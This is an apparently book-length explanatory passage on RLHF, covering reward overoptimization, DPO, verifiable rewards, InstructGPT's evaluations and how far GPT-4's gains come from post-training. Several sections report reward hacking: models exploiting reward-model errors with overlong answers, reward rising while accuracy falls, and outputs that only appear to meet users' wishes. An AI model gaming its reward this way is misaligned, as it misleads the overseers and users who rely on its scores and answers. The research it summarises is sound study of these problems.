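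The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion with a perfectly flexible network. Real training runs can stop very far from that point. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of reward would multiply the relative odds of a response by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A response that labelers prefer 73% of the time has an advantage of one point, so a model at the exact optimum would almost never give the other response. InstructGPT's training presumably stopped far short of that optimum after 500 rounds. The Bayesian reading gives the direction of the change, but the amount also depends on how long training lasts. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing such settings. It also does not explain why the reward in experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

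### Reward overoptimization

The reward model only approximates what people prefer, and reinforcement learning searches for responses that it scores highly. Some of these responses are good, and others exploit the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when this search goes on too long. Such overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

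Measuring the effect with human judges would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained language models using only the proxy scores, but could check the gold scores at every stage.

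At first both scores rose. Then the gold score leveled off and fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R after reinforcement learning fitted the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n responses, and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the curve was R(d) = d(a − bd). That curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still held.

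Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and began to decline later. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to when the decline began. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, probably because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

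A proxy score can mislead for at least two reasons. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, a very high score is probably partly luck. Under simple assumptions, if quality and error vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may give high scores to any long answer, including ones far longer than any a labeler saw. The researchers had observed this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

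The KL penalty is supposed to guard against this, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. OpenAI found that β = 0 gave poor results for InstructGPT, but the two findings are compatible if the InstructGPT runs all lasted equally long, because a run without a penalty would then have moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

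Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at how far one can safely go with a given amount of preference data. They analyze a simplified model in which the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average quality can rise by no more than

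s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model therefore stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm, and extra data raises the limit very slowly. In the most favorable case, p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 10%. Aouad and colleagues report that gains in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model followed the predicted square-root pattern closely.

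Experiments that use a reward model in place of people, as both studies do, can't detect an important source of error. Labelers may prefer a response that only appears to do what the user wanted, and a language model that learned to produce such responses would also score well by the gold standard.

A partial remedy is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kinds of responses it now has to score. Ouyang and colleagues say their last two steps can be repeated, though most of their comparisons used responses from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

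### Newer methods

By 2026 developers had several alternatives to the InstructGPT procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It follows from the exact solution above, which expresses the reward through the probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss gives, for one pair of responses,

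loss = − log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The quantity Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Training on this loss directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, so DPO, like RLHF, uses the information in rejected responses. But the responses are fixed in advance, as they are in supervised fine-tuning. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports a summarization test judged by GPT-4 in which DPO had a win rate of about 61%, compared with 57% for PPO. The models in the DPO study had at most 6 billion parameters.

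Overoptimization occurs even in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these results. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

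With AI feedback, a language model judges the responses in place of a labeler, much as the gold model did in the overoptimization experiments. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, the model judges them against written principles. Verma counts this among the standard topics of post-training. OpenAI used a related method for GPT-4, in which the model graded responses against written rules. AI labels are cheap, but the reward then reflects the judging model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

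Some tasks do not need a judge of preferences, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result can serve as the reward. According to Türkoğlu, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper format, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

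This kind of reward can be combined with the KL penalty, which Clay and colleagues include in their version of the objective. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, then at the optimum the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), while the relative probabilities of the right answers stay the same.

A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, but the reward can still be a poor measure of the goal. In his book on this type of training, Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Many requests, such as one for a story about a frog in ancient Greece, also have no checkable answer, so developers still depend on people or models to judge which response is better.

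## What feedback training changed in GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues used human judgments both to train InstructGPT and to test it. Their experiment is the cleanest comparison available for GPT-3, because InstructGPT and plain GPT-3 differ only in their post-training. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on about 3,200 prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. For each model, they counted how often labelers preferred its responses to those of the largest SFT model. Labelers also rated every response and marked specific faults, such as failing to attempt the task.

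### What labelers preferred

Labelers liked the outputs of the models trained with PPO best, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. Mixing pretraining text into PPO, as OpenAI did for the variant it normally calls InstructGPT, hardly affected labelers' preferences.

At 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time. For the few-shot version, the researchers put the same text in front of every request. Two of them each spent an hour looking for candidates, and they kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest scores from the reward model. GPT-3 might have done better with examples written for each task.

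The reward model's formula, which converts a difference in score into a probability of preference, allows a rough estimate of how much the prompt achieved. InstructGPT was preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.7 points. When GPT-3 was given the fixed prompt, the figure fell to 71%, or 0.9 points. By this estimate, the prompt closed about half the gap between the two models without any training.

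InstructGPT also beat the SFT model, in about 73% of comparisons. It beat few-shot GPT-3 in 71%, and the error margins overlap, so the two figures are too close to establish whether SFT or the few-shot prompt helped more. The ranking of SFT above few-shot GPT-3 comes from a direct comparison of the two.

Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. This preference doesn't mean that the small model knew as much. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 chose the right continuation of a short description 79% of the time on the HellaSwag test, compared with 56% for the small InstructGPT. GPT-3 was also much better at translating from French. Türkoğlu cautions that the preference result does not establish usefulness for engineering work.

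### Do the labelers' preferences generalize?

The labelers who wrote demonstrations and ranked responses for OpenAI might have preferred InstructGPT only because it was trained to match their tastes. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test used to choose the first group. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%).

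The test prompts could have favored InstructGPT too, since customers had written them for earlier instruction-tuned models. GPT-3 would lose many comparisons on bare instructions, whatever its capabilities. The researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to the ordinary GPT-3 models. These prompts often set up a document for the model to continue, such as a list of baby names that breaks off after "Theo". The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

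These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the quirks of a few people or that it won only because GPT-3 got unsuitable prompts. They provide less evidence about people outside OpenAI's circle. Both groups of labelers came from the same two contracting companies, and OpenAI set the standard for a good response. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so even the customers whose prompts were left out of training were a narrow group. Labelers also could only guess from the prompt what the customer wanted.

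One of InstructGPT's faults may result directly from OpenAI's instructions to its labelers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model learned this. Plain GPT-3 had answered that the cannonball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Labelers could well prefer the hedged answer to that one and so reward a bad habit, and another labeler from the same pool would probably do the same.

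### Training on public task collections

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether training on any set of instructions could explain InstructGPT's advantage. The test used FLAN and T0, two collections that other researchers had assembled from public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, with written instructions added. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and selected the best version with the reward model.

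The FLAN and T0 models got better ratings than plain GPT-3 on customers' prompts, but about the same as few-shot GPT-3. They did worse than the SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN model won only 30% of its comparisons with SFT and the T0 model won 27%, though Ouyang and colleagues call them "slightly worse". Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

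None of the three fine-tuned models had any reinforcement learning, so the gap between SFT and the other two, FLAN and T0, must come mainly from the training examples. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets contain little open-ended writing or brainstorming because they are hard to grade automatically. More training on the same data would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward scores stopped improving after about 400,000 examples. However, the comparison used requests from OpenAI's own customers, and a test made of public tasks could have favored FLAN or T0.

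OpenAI's own examples were also narrow in language, with more than 96% in English. InstructGPT still followed some instructions in other languages. When the researchers asked for the frog story in Swedish instead of French, it wrote the story mostly in English but twice used the Swedish word "groda" for the frog. They did not measure how often it follows non-English instructions.

### Truthfulness and invented content

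Some of the customers' prompts were closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 added other information in 41% of its responses to these prompts, and InstructGPT did so in 21%.

This improvement appears to come from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. OpenAI published figures for each stage of training, which put the rate of invented content at 41% for GPT-3, 8% for SFT and 17% for InstructGPT. (OpenAI does not explain why its announcement has 17% where the paper has 21%.) InstructGPT, which also had reinforcement learning, thus invented content about twice as often as the SFT model. One possible reason is that the demonstrations were short, which leaves little room for invention. Another is that OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness before truthfulness when they ranked responses for training.

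The results on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. This test has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Answers should be both true and informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by declining to comment. In the introduction to their paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but in the results section they called the improvements "small but significant". In statistics, "significant" means unlikely to be due to chance.

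The two descriptions seem to use different grading methods. The paper's detailed TruthfulQA scores come from language models that OpenAI had trained to judge the answers. For the models with 175 billion parameters, the table shows the percentage of answers graded both true and informative. The percentage graded true, whether informative or not, is in brackets.

| Text before the question | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
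|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six solved examples | 25 (28) | 27 (52) | 75 (76) | 69 (71) |
| An instruction to avoid myths and not to comment when unsure | 23 (57) | 26 (67) | 38 (88) | 49 (82) |
| Both | 24 (44) | 21 (85) | 59 (94) | 32 (61) |

InstructGPT's score is 2.7 times GPT-3's in the first row, 2.2 times in the second and 1.3 times in the third. OpenAI's announcement has only one pair of figures, 41% and 22%, a ratio of 1.8. "About twice" is a fair summary of these ratios.

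But the automatic grading overstated the gains of the PPO models. In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's three creators, for pointing this out. The smallest InstructGPT model scored higher than a GPT-3 of the same size in all three settings under automatic grading, but slightly lower under human grading. An automatic judge may, for instance, accept a hedged answer that a person would not.

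"Small but significant" is the better summary, and it describes the human grading. In the introduction to the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Ouyang and colleagues claim only that InstructGPT gave such answers "more often than GPT-3". The larger models kept most of their advantage on the questions that the test's creators had not selected for causing GPT-3 to answer wrongly.

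The figures in brackets also show that a model can become more truthful without becoming more useful. When given both the examples and the instruction, the SFT model gave true answers 85% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so it must mostly have declined to answer.

### Toxicity and bias

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings, some offensive, for a model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues drew 5,000 of them and scored the continuations with the Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates how toxic a text is. They gave the models the openings alone, after an instruction to be respectful, or after an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average toxicity scores at 175 billion parameters, where lower is better.

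| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when asked to be respectful, in which case its average toxicity score was 16% lower. The InstructGPT paper's headline figure of about 25% fewer toxic outputs may differ because it counts outputs instead of averaging scores. Without an instruction, the advantage disappeared, and labelers who read a sample of the continuations found the same pattern. When asked to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. On this test, feedback training made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, but changed its default behavior little.

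Labelers judged the SFT model's continuations the least toxic, but they also liked them least and thought they fitted the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or broken text. On customers' prompts, OpenAI found that both GPT-3 and InstructGPT rarely produced sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or encouraged abuse, and that InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3.

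InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias either. Winogender has pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun, for example a mechanic who has completed "he" or "she" as the subject of the same repair, and CrowS-Pairs has pairs that differ in a detail such as a person's name. The researchers computed the probability p that a model gives to one sentence of a pair, relative to the other, and from it the entropy

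H = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 if the model has no preference and 0 if it is certain. On CrowS-Pairs, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models both averaged 0.41, which is what a split of about 92 to 8 on every pair would give. With the instruction to be respectful, GPT-3 fell to 0.36 and InstructGPT to 0.24, or about 96 to 4.

By this measure, asking InstructGPT to be unbiased made it more biased. But the measure, entropy, is the same whether a model favors the stereotype or its opposite. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which of the two the models favored, and concluded that the instructed models were simply more certain of their choices.

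### The alignment tax

Training a model to satisfy users can make it worse at other tasks, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table below shows results from four of the public tests they used to measure it. SQuAD and DROP are reading tests, and many DROP questions also require counting or arithmetic. Answers on both are scored by how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer. HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct choices, and the translation scores measure similarity to a human translation. All the models have 175 billion parameters.

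| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
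| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Training with PPO alone lowered GPT-3's score by 18 points on SQuAD with examples in the prompt and by 13 points in translation. Mixing in pretraining text reversed all of the loss on SQuAD and most of the loss in translation, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. With examples in the prompt, it also correctly judged whether a passage supports a conclusion 76.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-3.

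The worst remaining loss is on DROP without examples, where InstructGPT scored 12 points below GPT-3. The SFT model scored almost as low, so reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause. Part of the loss may come from the format of the answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The reply "It was people aged 25 to 44" would be right, but only three of its seven words match, so a simple overlap score would give it 60 out of 100. When the prompt included examples of the expected form, InstructGPT scored only 2 points below GPT-3. But the PPO model was still well behind GPT-3 on DROP with examples, so wordy answers can't explain all of its losses.

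The tests don't settle whether InstructGPT wrote better summaries. For each of the twelve models, the paper lists identical scores on two summarization datasets, which looks like a copying error.

The exact weight given to pretraining text mattered little. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any weight γ of 20 or more recovered the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and labelers' ratings were much the same whatever the weight. The extra text doubled the training time. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long as usual, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below, even with the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues add that pretraining text can bring back unwanted behavior it contains, and suggest filtering out toxic material.

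## How much of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 comes from pretraining

InstructGPT and GPT-3 share a pretrained network, so the differences between them come from post-training. Someone who switched from davinci in 2022 to GPT-4 in 2023 got both a new pretrained network and new post-training. Separating the two effects requires four models, the old and new networks each with and without post-training.

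| | Base model | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | davinci | InstructGPT |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 base | gpt-4-0314, the public model |

Moving down a column changes the network, and moving along a row changes the post-training. The usual comparison, plain GPT-3 with the public GPT-4, runs along the diagonal and mixes both changes. If s is a model's score on some test, the difference splits into two parts:

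s(GPT-4 public) − s(davinci) = [s(GPT-4 base) − s(davinci)] + [s(GPT-4 public) − s(GPT-4 base)]

The bracket with the two base models is the effect of pretraining, and the bracket with the two versions of GPT-4 is the effect of post-training. The calculation could also use InstructGPT as the intermediate model instead of GPT-4 base. The total would stay the same, but the sizes of the two effects might change, because the same post-training can improve one network more than another.

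The changes grouped here under "pretraining" include different data, more computing power and, according to OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, training software that the company had entirely rebuilt over the previous two years. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. Post-training also differed, since OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's and added a separate reward for safety.

### Scores for the four models

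OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-4 papers don't give comparable scores for all four models on any one test. The table shows the available scores, with a dash where the papers give none. For the first three rows, the prompts included solved examples. DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 base | InstructGPT | GPT-4 base | GPT-4 with RLHF |
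|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9 | – | 86.4 | – |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 82.0 | 95.3 | – |
| DROP | 35.3 | 33.3 | 80.9 | – |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | – | – | 73.7 | 74.0 |

GPT-3's MMLU score comes from the paper that introduced the test, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which put up to five solved examples before each question. OpenAI used five for GPT-4 base. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%, and three smaller GPT-3 models scored about that. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, which makes k about 25% for GPT-3 and 82% for GPT-4 base. Neither model had any training on instructions or preferences, so RLHF played no part in this increase.

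HellaSwag and DROP let us compare the effect of the new network with that of post-training. The new network raised the score by 16 points on HellaSwag and 46 on DROP. Post-training raised GPT-3's HellaSwag score by only 3 points and lowered its DROP score by 2. The prompts differed slightly: Ouyang and colleagues used 15 solved examples for HellaSwag and 4 for DROP, while OpenAI gave GPT-4 10 and 3. Since GPT-3 had slightly more examples, this difference is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead.

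OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine translations of MMLU. In 24 of the 26 languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 had done in English. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training examples were in English. If roughly the same was true of GPT-4's post-training examples, post-training is very unlikely to have taught it subjects such as chemistry in Welsh.

Small differences between scores from separate papers mean little. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three different programs that researchers use to run MMLU. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that the GPT-4 paper used OpenAI's private snapshots, which outsiders cannot run. An outside MMLU score for the public GPT-4 would therefore be a poor way to fill the empty cell, because the prompts and software would differ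 from those used for the 86.4% score, as well as the RLHF.

OpenAI ran MMLU on the base GPT-4 model and the bar exam on the RLHF model, and people who quote both results often treat them as coming from the same model without noticing. Testing the base model on MMLU helps the comparison with davinci because it keeps post-training out of the result, but it also means the score doesn't directly describe the GPT-4 that people talked to.

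### The same exams with and without RLHF

The best evidence on GPT-4 is a test in an appendix to its technical report. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to both the base model and the RLHF model. Across 28 exams and exam sections, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

Scores on some individual exams changed much more than the average did, and some of these changes appear below. The AP exams are college-level tests for American high school students, the GRE is for applicants to graduate school, and the USNCO is a chemistry olympiad.

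| Exam | GPT-4 base | GPT-4 with RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| USNCO, local section | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |

Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The exams are short, so these changes are weak evidence that RLHF helps with some subjects, such as chemistry, and hurts others, such as economics. The GRE result corresponds to a rise from 23 to 27 right answers out of 40, and the SAT result to a fall from 53 to 50 out of 58. If RLHF were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, four changed answers would all go the same way one time in eight. The USNCO result corresponds to a gain of seven answers out of 60, which is harder to attribute to chance on its own, but we would expect a few results like this among 28 exams. OpenAI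 also sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so even the same model would not get exactly the same score twice.

The average change of 0.3 points is more reliable than the individual results, but it has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way, because the changes have a standard deviation of about 7 points across the exams. A large overall effect of RLHF is therefore very unlikely, but RLHF could still have raised or lowered the average by a point or two.

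Contamination is less of a problem when comparing the two versions of GPT-4 than when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledges that a minority of the exam problems appeared in GPT-4's training data. This could inflate GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but both versions of GPT-4 share the same pretraining and so had the same advantage.

OpenAI could not make the same comparison for free-response questions, such as essays. For the multiple-choice questions, it included solved examples from a similar exam in the prompt, each with an explanation and an answer, so the base model could answer by continuing the pattern. For most free-response questions, OpenAI just asked the model to answer. The RLHF model had been trained to respond to such requests, but a base model might continue with the next exam question instead, so a low score would not show that it lacked the knowledge.

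The solved examples also limit what we can conclude about RLHF from the multiple-choice result. They lead the model to answer in the expected form, which is much of what post-training would otherwise have to do. OpenAI found that RLHF adds little when the prompt already includes such examples. A person who types an exam question without them might not get equally good answers from both models.

The near-zero change may be the result of OpenAI's efforts to preserve exam performance rather than a property of RLHF itself. OpenAI's announcement says that RLHF lowers exam performance "without active effort" to prevent this, but doesn't explain what the effort was. For InstructGPT, mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning had recovered most of the losses on public tests, and OpenAI may have used something similar for GPT-4. If so, the 0.3-point change is the net effect of RLHF lowering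 the scores and this method raising them again.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gave a different result. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 base was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that a large gap opened after OpenAI applied the same RLHF process it had used for GPT-3.5. Much of the public GPT-4's lead on this test therefore came from post-training.

A plausible reason is that a false statement can be very likely text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless description of a mirror. The larger model had presumably learned the superstition better. More pretraining also teaches a network the facts that contradict a superstition, but the training objective rewards it for predicting what people are likely to write next. RLHF can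 reward it for stating the facts if labelers prefer true answers.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a version of TruthfulQA in which the model has to choose a true answer over attractive false ones. GPT-4 with RLHF did not choose the saying "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", but it still missed details. In one example, it wrongly picked Elvis Presley as the son of an actor.

OpenAI published GPT-4's TruthfulQA scores as a chart. Papers With Code 2's *Question Answering on TruthfulQA*, a community-built list of results, gives the RLHF version of GPT-4 59%, possibly an estimate from that chart. This figure can't be compared with the 69% of true and informative answers that InstructGPT got with solved examples, because InstructGPT wrote its own answers and a language model graded them.

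If OpenAI compared base models with base models and tuned models with tuned models, the same post-training process helped GPT-4 more than it helped GPT-3.5. The effect of post-training then depends on the pretrained network, so there is no single correct way to divide the total gain between pretraining and post-training. It would be accurate to say that RLHF produced the gain, since it appeared only after RLHF, and also that pretraining made it possible, since the weaker network gained less from the same process.

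RLHF doesn't make a model truthful about everything. Ouyang and colleagues asked their models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced a series of questions and answers about socks and the awakened mind. InstructGPT produced an answer in which some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The answer included several other theories before acknowledging that there was no hard evidence for any of them. The researchers suspect their training data contained too few questions with false premises.

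### What users notice

Exam scores are a narrow measure of the difference between two assistants. When people judge the responses themselves, post-training matters much more.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, though both were built on the same network. The GPT-4 technical report compares two post-trained models built on different networks. On 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and the API, labelers preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. The reward model's formula converts these percentages into score differences of about 1.7 and 0.9 points. By this rough calculation, labelers saw about twice as much improvement from adding post-training to GPT-3 as from replacing a post-trained GPT-3.5 with a post-trained GPT-4.

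The two figures come from different prompts and probably different labelers. GPT-3.5 was already a stronger network than GPT-3, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would look bigger. GPT-4's post-training was also newer than GPT-3.5's, so the 0.9 points don't come purely from the network.

The calculation fits OpenAI's statement at the time that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation and showed only once a task was complex enough. It showed on the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom 10% and GPT-4 near the top 10%. Both models had post-training, so the ability to follow instructions probably doesn't explain the gap.

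The share of the gap that comes from pretraining therefore depends on the measure. On MMLU, pretraining accounts for nearly all of the gap, provided that RLHF changed GPT-4's MMLU score as little as it changed the exam average. On TruthfulQA, post-training accounts for a large part. For someone who types a short request and wants a usable answer, post-training may well account for most of the difference, because plain GPT-3 often did not answer.

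### Capability and elicitation

In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI attributes the model's capabilities mainly to pretraining and its steering to post-training. OpenAI adds that the base model needs prompt engineering before it will answer the exam questions. Accepting this division depends on whether a model counts as capable of a task it can do only with careful prompting.

Write s(m, q) for the score of model m when the text q comes before each question, and q₀ for an empty q. The score s(m, q₀) then measures what the model does when a user simply asks. OpenAI seems to use "capability" for something closer to

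C(m) = max s(m, q), over all q in Q

where Q is the set of prompts that the tester allows. Q has to have limits, because a prompt could otherwise contain the answers. A reasonable rule is that the same text must precede every question and that the tester must choose it before seeing the test.

The difference C(m) − s(m, q₀) is how many points a user loses by just asking the question. For GPT-3 it was at least 27 points on WebQuestions, but it can also be small. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, Brown and colleagues measured 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with several. The passage and earlier turns probably made it clear that an answer should come next.

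Nobody can try every prompt in Q, so researchers can find only a lower limit for C(m). A high score shows that the model has the capability, but a low score may mean only that the tester hasn't found the right prompt. Ouyang and colleagues warn that GPT-3's reply about the socks does not fully reflect its ability to answer questions, because they had not prompted it to do so.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 did much worse than InstructGPT even with six solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 may have lacked an ability that feedback training added, or a better prompt might have brought out the same answers. It is hard to decide between these explanations because trying more prompts could prove the second one right but never quite rule it out.

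The best of several outputs also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. GPT-3 answered the question about a list in computer code about half the time. If attempts are independent, at least one of three will produce an answer in about seven cases out of eight, so in that sense GPT-3 can do the task. But someone has to read all three outputs and recognize the answer, and an application that showed users only the first output would leave about half of them without one.

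C(m) is still the right quantity for many purposes, such as estimating the best result a developer could get after a week of work on a prompt, or what a skilled person could do with a model. For most people who use a chatbot, s(m, q₀) is the better description. OpenAI's exam comparison shows that RLHF barely changed something close to C(m) for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, but the comparison did not measure s(m, q₀), where RLHF was likely to matter most.

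### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI's exam result also reflects the training methods of 2023. The reinforcement learning in that comparison relied mainly on human preferences, and people may prefer a response for its tone or form as much as for its correctness. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which trains a model directly to solve the kind of problem found in exams.

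The effect can be much larger. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on a mathematics competition. Whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, a 2026 model that has gone through it may, unlike GPT-4, owe a large share of its exam scores to post-training.

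## Confidence and variety after tuning

Suppose a web page contains a quiz question about the capital of Australia, and a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 25%. These numbers estimate how the page continues, including the chance that its writer got the answer wrong. After RLHF, the network still gives every token a probability, and software still draws tokens from those probabilities, but training has shifted them toward responses that earn high scores. "Canberra" may now have 99%, although the network has learned nothing new about Australia. Because of that shift, the 99% is not an estimate of how a page continues, as the 70% was.

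The difference comes from the training objectives. In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that, given everything the network has learned, one of two answers has a 70% chance of being right. Giving that answer a probability of 70% produces an average loss of 0.61. Giving it 95% raises the average to 0.93, because the loss is much larger in the three cases in ten where the other answer is right.

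Tuning can also use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a question has two possible answers and the likelier one is right 70% of the time, a model that gives that answer 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always gives it gets 0.70. Maximizing the reward therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer toward 100%, and only the KL penalty or an early end to training limits this. This makes a tuned model's probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence and can make its answers less varied.

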